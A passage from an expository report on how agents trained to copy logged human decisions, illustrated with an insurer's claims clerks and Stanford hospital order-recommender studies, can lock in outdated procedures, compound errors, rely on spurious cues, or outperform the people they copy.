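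t = 30 / (1 − 2s) months.

Without the agent (s = 0), the new procedure takes 30 months to catch up with the old one in the log. If the agent handles a quarter of the cases, it takes 60. At s = 0.5, the agent adds cases handled the old way as fast as the staff add cases handled the new way, so the old procedure keeps its 30-month lead forever, and at any higher share the lead grows. The agent will then keep approving claims on a photograph even though every clerk has stopped.

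The formula also assumes that the number of cases per month and the agent's share of them stay constant, and that the builders keep retraining the agent on the whole log, with every month weighted equally. It further assumes that nobody corrects the agent's actions and that the agent cannot tell old cases from new. The table gives the number of months before the new procedure makes up half the training data, first under these assumptions and then with one of them changed.

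| Agent's share of cases | Original assumptions | Agent samples | Builders leave out the agent's entries | Four-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 46 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 65 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | never | 90 | 60 | never |
| 0.75 | never | 450 | 120 | never |

A sampling agent does not lock in, because it sometimes follows the new procedure and so adds examples of it to the log. The old procedure's share after t months is (30/(30 + t))^(1 − s), which falls towards zero for any s below 1, though very slowly when s is close to 1. If the agent later takes over every case, the shares stay on average where they were at the takeover. The log then behaves like a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) used a generalised version of this urn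 to model how police forces decide where to patrol.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, tested the difference between sampling an answer and choosing the most likely one. In each round they added examples labelled by humans and by the current model, then trained a new model on all the data so far. One experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the labelled people were women. The first model labelled 90% of them as women, and after 16 rounds this rose to 97% when the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In a text experiment, they counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text when the model searched for the most likely continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled. The effect was much smaller in another image task, where the majority's share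 rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

The human labels in these experiments came from a fixed distribution, and mathematical work on model collapse (the decay of models trained on their own output) often assumes the same. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), for example, defines "human data" as data from any fixed external distribution. The experiments support the claim that choosing the most likely answer amplifies a majority. Because the distribution was fixed, they did not test whether an old majority can persist when people have changed their minds. At present, only the arithmetic supports that claim.

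Weighting recent months more heavily shortens the wait but leaves the threshold at one half, because the agent's latest actions are as recent as the clerks'. This weighting is most useful before launch. If the insurer launches the agent in month 36 with a four-month half-life, the agent follows the new procedure from the start, and its logged actions reinforce that procedure. With equal weights, launching in month 36 leaves a further wait of 24/(1 − 2s) months. If the builders never retrain the agent, it keeps using the old procedure regardless of its share of the work.

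Whether the agent's entries are marked depends on the software. In hospitals, suggestions that clinicians accept become indistinguishable from what the clinicians wrote, according to *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026). If the builders can identify the agent's entries and leave them out of the training data, the loop disappears. More generally, there is no such loop when the new training data do not depend on the model's decisions, according to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023). Even then, the wait grows with s, because fewer clerks are left to produce examples of the new procedure. The loop can also run through written instructions. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), a second agent reads an agent's past runs and writes reusable instructions from them. If the first agent followed the old procedure, the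 instructions may well include it.

The staff may not behave as the formula assumes either. If they follow the new procedure in only 80% of their cases, that procedure can become the majority practice only if the agent handles less than 37.5% of all cases. Staff may also pick up the agent's habits. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result. It found sudden, lasting drops in diversity in usage data after the release of new GPT models. This is consistent with the loop but does not show that anyone kept an outdated procedure because of it. Reviewers who correct the agent have the opposite effect. If they correct half of its decisions and the log records the corrected versions, an agent that handles 80% of the cases does no more harm than an uncorrected one that handles 40%.

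Growth in the number of claims shortens the wait but does not change the threshold. How the insurer divides the work matters more, because the formula applies separately to each kind of case the agent can tell apart. If an agent handles every windscreen claim and nothing else, then s = 1 for windscreens and no clerk is left to show it the new procedure, even if those claims are only 20% of the total, well below the threshold.

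### Errors that grow over a long task

The calculations so far treat a claim as a single decision, but an agent usually takes many steps, and each action affects what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a clone's errors can therefore compound, with a bound on total error that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it stays in situations the operators also met. Its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. It then makes about 2 mistakes on average over 20 steps, compared with 0.2 if errors were independent, and about 7 over 40 steps, compared with 0.4.

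A change of practice can put an agent in unfamiliar situations even if the agent makes no mistakes. If garages start sending invoices unasked, an agent trained only on the first 30 months has no examples of what to do when an invoice contradicts the photograph. Logs of competent staff also contain few examples of fixing mistakes, such as getting money back after a clerk pays the wrong sum.

Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. Earlier analyses counted errors step by step, while theirs compares whole sequences of actions. For operators who always do the same thing in the same situation, and a clone trained with the log-probability objective, the expected shortfall against the operators is at most

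8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded tasks, R is the largest possible total reward for a task, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with length, so the bound grows in proportion to length rather than to its square. The result requires that the model can represent the operators' actual policy and that log|Π| does not grow with length, as when the model uses the same parameters at every step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

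The insurer's log does not fit these conditions well. Without dates, it looks like the record of a single clerk who chooses the old procedure at random five times in six. Foster and colleagues found that clones improve more slowly as the log grows when the operators act randomly. When every step earns a reward, the number of recorded tasks a clone needs can again rise with the square of the task's length.

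The model may also be unable to represent what the clerks did. Suppose the rule change affected five steps of a claim, and the model sees only the current screen. It then chooses independently at each step, so the chance that a sampled claim follows one procedure throughout is (5/6)^5 + (1/6)^5, or 40%. The other 60% mix the two procedures in ways no clerk did. A model that sees the whole claim avoids this, because its first choice shows which procedure it is following. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can again grow with length when a model cannot represent its demonstrators, and that no training method that scores one step at a time fully prevents this growth.

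*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, as in steering a car, but at most polynomially when an agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as approving a claim or requesting an invoice.

Language models can add to the problem because they condition on their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Accuracy on later turns fell as they planted more errors, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Agents can also recover from errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76% of those of the same type. But an agent that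 completes an obsolete procedure without trouble sees no error message to prompt a recovery.

All these results measure how far a clone falls short of its demonstrators. Foster and colleagues stress that the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad, so a clone with no compounding error would still approve five in six claims on the basis of a photograph.

### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also match the log closely by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light almost perfectly. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A model with the dashboard masked drives better, even though it has less information.

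Wang and colleagues trained two models in a realistic driving game, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without it. The model with the path predicted human driving better on recordings it had not seen. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other model did and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the game Pong, where displaying the player's previous action on the screen improved the clone's predictions but lowered its scores.

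Something similar could make the insurer's agent drop the new procedure. Suppose a claim's status changes to "awaiting invoice" as soon as a clerk clicks the request button, and the recorder saves the screen a moment after the click. Every recorded invoice request then has that status, and no recorded approval on a photograph does. The agent learns to request an invoice when the status is "awaiting invoice". It makes the same decision as the clerks on every claim in the log, including claims held back for testing. When the agent handles new claims, the status never appears before the request, so it approves every claim on the photograph.

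A clone that sees past actions may learn to repeat them, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. The rule changed only once in 36,000 claims. If the model can see how a clerk handled the previous claim, repeating that action is right for all but one of the remaining 35,999, or 99.997%. An agent that learned to do this would follow the current rule if the claim before its first one happened to include an invoice. It would pass most tests at launch, then keep following the old rule after the insurer next changed it.

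Researchers have found separate fixes for many cases of causal confusion, but no general fix that takes few resources. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) survey these cases in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and call the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They note that some researchers instead attribute the failures to situations unfamiliar to the clone. Under either explanation, the insurer cannot tell from a high agreement score on recorded claims what the agent will do with live ones.

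### What the log cannot show about alternatives

Behavioural cloning ignores results. Recording how each claim turned out and training the agent to prefer actions with good outcomes is a natural improvement, but the log still contains the outcome only of the action the clerk took. For 30 months nobody asked for an invoice, so nobody knows how many of the 30,000 approvals asking for one would have prevented.

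Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as an example. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a medical case in which treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. The study relied on experts' guesses for the uncertain cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is harder when the decision-maker knew something that is missing from the record. For example, a clerk may have rung the garage before approving a claim. Records often omit the reasons for decisions as well. *Trace2Policy* (2026), which builds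 agents from recordings of experts, notes that process mining recovers the flow of activities but not why people made particular decisions.

A standard method estimates how well a new policy π would have done from results recorded under the operators' policy π₀. It averages

r · π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

over the log, where r is the recorded result. Actions that the new policy would take more often than the operators did count for more. This works only if the operators sometimes took every action that the new policy might take. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that otherwise a learner can choose badly even with unlimited data. In their example, results range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). The method may pick a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if the worse policy takes unrecorded actions 60% of the time. The estimate counts those actions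 as 0, which on this scale is a perfect result.

The insurer's log contains both procedures, but never in the same month, so their recorded costs reflect different levels of fraud. Suppose fraud and paperwork cost an average of 2 units per claim during the 30 months of the old procedure, when fraud was mostly rare. Fraud is now common, and the new procedure costs 4 units per claim where the old one would cost 12. The log shows a cost of 2 for the old procedure and 4 for the new. An agent trained to minimise recorded costs would choose the old photograph procedure, and this time the log would appear to support that choice.

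### How this differs from the competency trap

The competency trap that Levitt and March describe depends on good results with the old procedure, but a clone can preserve the procedure without them. The old procedure's 83% share came from counting cases, and it would be the same if the procedure had lost money on every claim.

The two mechanisms therefore preserve different practices. A much better new procedure tends to break a competency trap, but the size of its advantage makes no difference to a clone. If the clerks have followed a new rule for six months out of 36, the clone gives it a probability of one-sixth, whether the rule halves the insurer's losses or barely reduces them.

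Failure pushes people to change a routine, but when the agent pays a fraudulent claim on the basis of a photograph and the log doesn't mark the payment as a mistake, the next clone has one more example of approving on a photograph. Clerks who leave a competency trap have to work through the difficult early uses of the new procedure, but builders who know the date of the change can drop the older months from the log before they train. That has drawbacks too, which are discussed in "Retraining and other corrections".

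## When a copy does better than the people it copied

A copy trained on a log often does better than the people who produced the log, even though the log includes their mistakes. Researchers have reported this for factory managers, psychologists, crane operators and chess players, with the earliest result more than sixty years old. If copies usually improve on their originals, the insurer has much less to fear from an agent trained on its clerks' work. Whether it can count on that depends on which of the clerks' errors the copy removes.

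### Formulas fitted to people's own decisions

Bowman (1963)gave an early version of the idea in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, which looked at how companies schedule production and employment. A planner might set next month's output at a multiple of expected sales, less a fraction of the stock in the warehouse. The usual way to find those two numbers is to work out what overtime, storage and shortages cost. Bowman instead derived such numbers from management's past decisions and tried the resulting rules on half a dozen test cases.

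Bowman's theory was that managers decide well on average but may vary a great deal from one decision to the next, so a rule that always does what they do on average should beat them. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, tested this at an electronics firm. When the manager had little information about future sales, plans based on average past behaviour did considerably better than the manager's own initial plans. *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, a later study that used a business game, distinguished erratic decisions from biased ones. A rule built from a manager's average can correct only the erratic ones, so if the manager always orders too much, the rule will too.

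Psychologists ran larger tests. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic as opposed to neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings from the scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the formulas, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. Even when he built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

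Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently at different times, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), collected five such comparisons, including one of his own from 1971. In his study, members of a University of Oregon admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and the faculty later rated the students who got in. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of .19, although Dawes could calculate this from only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had changed its scale. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome in each study.

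| What people had to predict | People | Formulas copying them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

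The copies did better than the people every time, but the last two columns suggest that this owed little to people's skill in weighing evidence. Dawes and a colleague made the random-weight formulas by keeping only the direction of each cue (better grades count in an applicant's favour) and choosing its weight at random. These formulas did about as well as the copies, and formulas that weighted every cue equally did better. People contributed the choice of cues and the direction of each, and the rest, in the researchers' phrase, was to "know how to add".

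Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas do better than the people they copy. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified an average of 44.4 firms correctly, and the formulas that copied them averaged 43.3. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly.

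The insurer's choice of cues went out of date. For 30 months the clerks looked at a photograph, and a formula fitted to data from those months would use the photograph very consistently.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose the clerks also estimate repair costs, and that they all use the same outdated price list, which makes every estimate 2 units too low. Each clerk also makes individual errors, which average zero and have a standard deviation of 3. One clerk's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the true cost, is 2² + 3² = 13. If n clerks independently estimate the same repair and the insurer takes the average, their individual errors partly cancel, and the mean squared error falls to

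2² + 3²/n

For ten clerks it is 4.9. No number of clerks brings it below 4, because they all use the same price list.

Copying one clerk removes less error than this. Part of her individual error comes from consistent quirks, such as always underestimating paintwork, and the rest comes from day-to-day inconsistency. If quirks account for 4 of the 9 and inconsistency for 5, a perfectly consistent copy of a typical clerk still has the 4 from quirks, for a total error of 4 + 4 = 8. A consistent copy of ten clerks' average practice also cancels most of the quirks, reducing their contribution to 0.4 and the total to 4 + 0.4 = 4.4.

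Goldberg's results mostly follow this pattern. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached a correlation of .35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average reached .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, and the formula left out some good judgement that was not linear.

His data also allow a rough look at the shared part. He used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy r into components:

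r = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and R_s how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it falls below 1 when the judge gives the scores the wrong relative importance. C captures any accuracy that linear formulas miss. Replacing the judge with a formula doesn't change G, but it makes R_s equal to 1 and removes the second term, leaving G · R_e.

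For the typical psychologist G was .68, and for the average of all 29 it was only .72. Pooling so many people barely corrected the way they weighed the scores, which suggests that they mostly weighed them wrongly in the same way. Goldberg quotes a warning to this effect from Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse it too. In Dawes's figures for the same patients, formulas fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46 on patients not used in the fitting. (Learning from outcomes instead of actions has its own difficulties, which "Retraining and other corrections" takes up.)

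Correlation cannot detect an error that shifts every estimate by the same amount. If every estimate is 2 too low, the estimates still rise and fall with the true costs, so the correlation does not change. These studies could therefore detect that a group misjudged which patients were worse than others, but not that its standard was uniformly too strict or too lax.

### The clean-up effect

Donald Michie and others who trained programs to copy physical skills in the 1990s found a similar improvement, which they called the clean-up effect. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) reviews the main experiments. In one, three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a set route, from take-off to landing, and the simulator recorded about 90,000 events. Because their flying styles differed, Sammut, Michie and two colleagues built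 a separate autopilot from each person's log.

Each autopilot consisted of decision trees, which are nested if-then tests on readings such as altitude and heading. The researchers pruned branches that rested on little evidence, cutting more and more until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest version that still flew. It flew very smoothly, apparently because pruning had removed the spurious movements and late corrections that came from the pilots' lapses of attention.

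Models trained to copy people operating a simulated container crane also outperformed those people. At a telephone factory, researchers trained a model to copy the scheduler who assigned workers to the production line, using decisions from 200 shifts. Over 25 simulated shifts with random disruptions, the model did at least as well as the scheduler.

Copying could even capture skills that people had but could not describe. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) reports that two students learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart, then spent about a week trying to write their technique as a program. None of their programs completed the task. One of the students later obtained several working controllers by running a learning program on two recordings of his own performance.

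Bratko writes that researchers had "occasionally" seen clones beat their originals in every task they studied. But a given log might not yield a successful clone, and small changes to the task could make a working one fail. One reason, according to Sammut, is that a pilot at the right altitude in calm air has nothing to correct, so the log contains few examples of recovery. A later experiment added random turbulence during the recordings and produced more robust autopilots.

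Pruning can also discard a new practice. A rare action may be a mistake or the first sign of a better procedure, and the number of examples isn't enough to tell which. One month after the insurer began to require invoices, only one in 31 of its recorded claims would include a request for an invoice. Unless the model could tell recent claims from older ones, pruning would probably remove the new rule along with the clerks' mistakes.

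### Chess models that outplay their teachers

More recently, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained the kind of network that underlies language models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three different strengths.

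At a temperature close to zero, where the models nearly always played their most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95%, so the first model was much stronger than the players it had learned from. When the models sampled their moves in the ordinary way, the advantage disappeared.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a model that samples its moves cannot outperform the best expert it copied. If every expert contributes equally to the data for each situation, the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which is no better than the best expert's. Choosing the most probable move instead amounts to a majority vote. Weak players make different blunders, so the votes for bad moves are split, while many of the players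 vote for a sound move. In a test of the first model, switching from sampling to the most probable move raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, and by more than five in some positions.

The third model did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied, and they think this left less individual error for the vote to remove. They also stress that their evidence is about removing errors and does not show a model finding solutions that people could not.

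Voting strengthens whichever answer starts out ahead. If eleven clerks each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the right procedure, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time. This is why the same low temperature that improved the chess models' play also made the insurer's agent use the photograph rule on every claim, when the clerks had used it on five in six.

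### Doctors' orders compared with guidelines

Chess programs can identify the better move, but decisions in office and hospital work can rarely be checked this way. Researchers at Stanford used clinical guidelines as the standard instead. They used hospital records from 2010 to 2013 to train programs to recommend orders, such as tests and drugs, for newly admitted patients. One program learned from the patients of all clinicians, and another only from the patients of 397 clinicians whose patients had died less often than expected. The researchers matched the two groups so that their patients were similar.

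They then scored each list against guidelines for six common diagnoses, using AUROC. This is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen order that the guideline recommends above a randomly chosen one that it does not. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Source of the order list | AUROC against guidelines |
|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 |
| Clinicians with low patient mortality | 0.79–0.84 |
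| Order sets written by hand at the hospital | 0.65–0.77 |

These scores compare the programs with hand-written lists, not with the clinicians' own orders, so they do not show a copy beating the people it copied. The study is still probably the best evidence for copying in a case like the insurer's, because it used records of real work and a standard from outside those records. It also counts against the assumption that a company should copy only its best performers, as Vercel did with its salesperson. But the program that learned from everyone had data on 5,230 patients, while the one that learned from the low-mortality group had data on 1,046, so part of the first program's lead may come from having five times as much data.

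The researchers also compared the lists with what clinicians ordered for patients who did better than expected. The lists based on all clinicians scored 0.91 on average, those based on the low-mortality group 0.87, and the hand-written sets 0.78. This comparison is weaker evidence about obsolete practice, because an outdated order that every clinician used would count as correct.

Even the comparison with guidelines could easily miss a single outdated order. If a guideline recommends 20 of 1,000 possible orders, and a program ranks them perfectly except for putting one superseded drug at the top, only one in 980 of the comparisons is wrong and the list scores 0.999. High scores do show that these clinicians' common habits largely agreed with the guidelines, but not what the same program would recommend after a guideline changed. Hospital data can lose their value within months, as "Evidence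 from hospital records and systems in use" describes.

### When the whole group is out of date

All the insurer's clerks followed the photograph rule because their employer told them to. They share almost all of the error it now causes, so neither a larger group of clerks nor a more consistent copy of them would reduce it. Choosing the best clerk wouldn't help either if she followed the same rule.

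Clerks sometimes approve claims late on a Friday without opening the photograph. If this happens in 5% of claims and nothing in the model's input distinguishes those claims from the rest, an agent that always takes the most likely action will drop the habit and so improve on the staff. But if the log includes the time of day and most clerks skip the photograph at that hour, the agent will skip it on every late Friday claim, including those a careful colleague would have checked.

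An outdated copy may still be more accurate than an up-to-date person for a while. In the example of the clerks' cost estimates, if the clerks switch to a correct price list while the agent keeps the old one, a clerk's mean squared error falls from 13 to 9. An agent that copied ten clerks still does better, with an error of 4.4. The clerk becomes more accurate than the agent only once the old list is wrong by more than about 2.9 units. If it is wrong by 5 units, the agent's error is 25.4.

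But while the clerks still use the old list, comparing them with the agent won't show that the list is out of date. When the list is wrong by 5, a clerk's error is 34, and the agent looks better than the clerks even though both are doing badly. To find the problem, the insurer would have to compare the estimates with what garages eventually charged.

The insurer can benefit when the builders remove the old cases. If clerks under the new rule randomly forget to ask for the invoice on one claim in ten, an agent that learns only from the months under that rule and always takes the most likely action will ask for it every time.

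## Evidence from hospital records and systems in use

An insurer that trains its agent only on claims handled since the rule changed gives up most of its data. Hospital records provide the best available measurement of how much such a loss of data harms performance. Ordering software records each test and drug a clinician requests and when, so researchers can train a program on one year's orders and compare its suggestions with what clinicians did later. There is less evidence from systems in use, and it consists mostly of single cases, including a medical school's admissions program that copied discrimination by the school's selectors.

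### How quickly old orders lose their value

The Stanford researchers whose order lists agreed fairly well with clinical guidelines also studied how far back such a program should look. In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions* (2016), Chen, Goldstein and colleagues tested a recommender that works much like Amazon's "customers who bought A also bought B". It counts how often two items, such as a diagnosis and a drug, appear in the same patient's record within 24 hours. Given the start of a new admission, it ranks 1,270 possible orders by how strongly past records link them to what has happened so far. The program copies past practice with no information about which orders helped. It is not an agent, because it only makes suggestions.

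The researchers trained separate versions on data from different years and tested them on about 26,000 admissions in 2013. They gave each version data from the first four hours of an admission and compared its list of orders with the orders clinicians placed over the next 24 hours.

| Training data | AUROC | Share of top ten suggestions that clinicians ordered | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
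| 2009 | 0.888 | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 0.922 | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| 2009–2012 | 0.919 | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| 2013 | 0.924 | 38.0% | 16.5% |

AUROC here measures predictions against the orders that clinicians placed, not against a guideline. Weighted recall is the share of those orders that appeared in a top ten chosen to favour distinctive orders, with rarer orders counting for more. The 2012 version performed almost as well as one trained on 2013 data, which no hospital could have had in time. Adding data from the three earlier years nearly tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse.

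The 2009 data scored only slightly lower than the 2012 data on AUROC, probably because much of a hospital's ordering is routine, but its weighted recall was less than a fifth of the 2012 figure. Anyone deciding whether an old log is still usable should check weighted recall too, since a change of practice often affects a few specific orders but not the routine ones.

In a 2017 follow-up, the group found that a model trained on just one month of 2012 records still predicted 2013 orders better than one trained on all of 2009, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.88. Clinicians placed 27% of the orders suggested by the 2012 model, compared with 22% for the 2009 model. The 2012 model's suggestions covered 52% of what clinicians ordered, compared with 43% for the 2009 model.

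Even the 2009 version beat the order sets that hospital committees write by hand, which had an AUROC of 0.81, precision of 16% and recall of 35%. Four-year-old habits were therefore still a useful guide to what clinicians would do. But the comparison favours a model that copies clinicians, because a committee may deliberately omit a test that clinicians order too often, and its order set then scores lower when they order the test anyway.

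When the researchers gave all the records from 2009 to 2012 equal weight, the full set predicted no better than the most recent records alone. It predicted better than those recent records when the weight of each record halved about every four months, the half-life used in the weighting calculation in "What copying does to the practices in a log".

Four months is an average over everything one hospital ordered, and some practices age much faster than others. To measure this, Chen and colleagues listed the orders most strongly associated with each common diagnosis in 2009 and again in 2012. They compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap:

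RBO = Σ (1 − p) · p^(k−1) · A_k

A_k is the share of the top k orders that appear on both lists, and p, set to 0.98, controls how much weight the top of the list gets. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Admissions for chemotherapy scored 0.67, pneumonia 0.35 and joint pain 0.29. The program predicted 2013 orders better for more stable diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.63.

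The pneumonia lists show how a single half-life can discount old records that may become useful again. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the list included flu tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012 the pandemic had passed, and antibiotics such as azithromycin and ceftriaxone were near the top. The 2009 orders suited patients at the time and would be the most useful records in the database if a similar pandemic arrived, but a program with a four-month half-life would barely take them into account.

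Some of the apparent change was unrelated to medical judgement. The hospital replaced one laboratory test for respiratory viruses with another, and the program treated the two as unrelated orders. Changes in diagnostic coding may also have moved some patients from "pneumonia" to "sepsis". A log of office work would have the same problem whenever the software department renamed a button.

The staff also changed. About a third of the people who placed orders in one year did not appear in the next, and newcomers made up 29% to 41% of each year's group. Chen and colleagues say this turnover may have influenced their results. It also fits March's simulation, since new people kept supplying the program with examples of changing practice.

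### Matching later practice

These results all measure how well a program predicted what clinicians did next, whether or not it was good care. Chen and colleagues point out that their study offers "no assurance" that common orders reflect good decisions.

In 2009, the joint pain lists featured tests for arthritis, including a cell count of the joint fluid. By 2012, two laxatives headed the list, and intravenous hydromorphone, an opioid, was in the top ten. Opioids cause constipation, which explains the laxatives. The researchers suspect that medical teams had taken over some of these patients from surgeons. A program that suggested opioids would have matched the newer practice better, and would have scored the same whether the drugs helped or harmed those patients. Using recent data therefore protects against obsolete practice only if the newer practice is better.

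A later Stanford model had a longer gap between its training and test data. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained a neural network on orders from before 2011, tuned it on orders from 2011, and tested it on later ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.81 for a simpler statistical model. In cases where clinicians used a hand-written order set, 32% of the network's suggestions matched their orders, against 15% for the set itself, at about the same recall. The only time features the paper describes are the month and the hour, both coded as repeating cycles. From these alone, the network could not tell January 2009 from January 2010.

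The researchers did not compare old training data with new, so the result does not show how much the gap reduced performance. They warn that this kind of model may be unsuitable if past ordering was incorrect, and they want to keep manually written order sets so that care can be designed deliberately. Their network can also recommend which order set to open. In that use, it copies only past choices of order set, and a committee still decides what each set contains.

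The Stanford group has also tested the older recommender with physicians working through simulated cases. In one report, 43 physicians placed orders for five cases, with or without the program, and a panel of clinicians scored whether each order was appropriate. The average difference per order was −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.20, so the program made no clear difference. This is a better test than matching later orders because clinicians judged the care. In another report, with 34 physicians, those who had the program available placed 17.1 orders per case, compared with 15.8 without it. In a real hospital, the extra orders would enter the records that the next version learns from. Neither experiment tested obsolete practice, which would require giving physicians a deliberately outdated program.

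### When the correct action changes overnight

Training on recent data works well when practice changes gradually, because clinicians keep producing examples of what they now do. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warn about sudden changes, such as a drug safety alert. Someone can edit a rule-based system by hand on the day of the alert, but a system that learns from records has "no prior data to retrain the system with" and may keep reinforcing what they call outmoded practice. Their example is a drug withdrawn for safety reasons when the system has no historical data on the alternative.

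A hospital could solve part of this problem by blocking the withdrawn drug in the software, which needs no data. But a block doesn't provide a replacement. In a recommender like Stanford's, the next order on the list would move up, whether or not it was a sensible substitute. Blood tests that clinicians ordered only because of the drug's side effects could also stay on the list until the records included enough new patients who hadn't had them. With a four-month half-life and full compliance by the staff, the new practice would take about four months to outweigh the old one, which is reasonable for a change in antibiotic preferences but much too slow for a dangerous drug.

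Challen and colleagues presented the problem as a forecast, listing it among medium-term risks. In the milder, documented case of ageing that they cite, a model that predicted acute kidney injury gave more false alarms as the condition became less common. The patients had changed in that case, whereas withdrawing a drug changes the correct action. They also describe research suggesting that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A program that was wrong only about one withdrawn drug would meet the first of these conditions.

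More recent papers examine what happens when guidelines change, but mostly in language models, which learn from text. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that a model with no access to outside documents may give superseded advice, and proposes testing models on successive revisions of clinical guidance. Supplying the new guidance isn't always enough. When a supplied document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the model may still give the old advice, or it may follow the document even when the document is wrong.

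*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model with outdated knowledge might assign the wrong stage to a tumour, which would distort the treatment plan, or might recommend cancer treatments that current guidelines no longer support. One of its examples is a 2024 European urology guideline that recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan.

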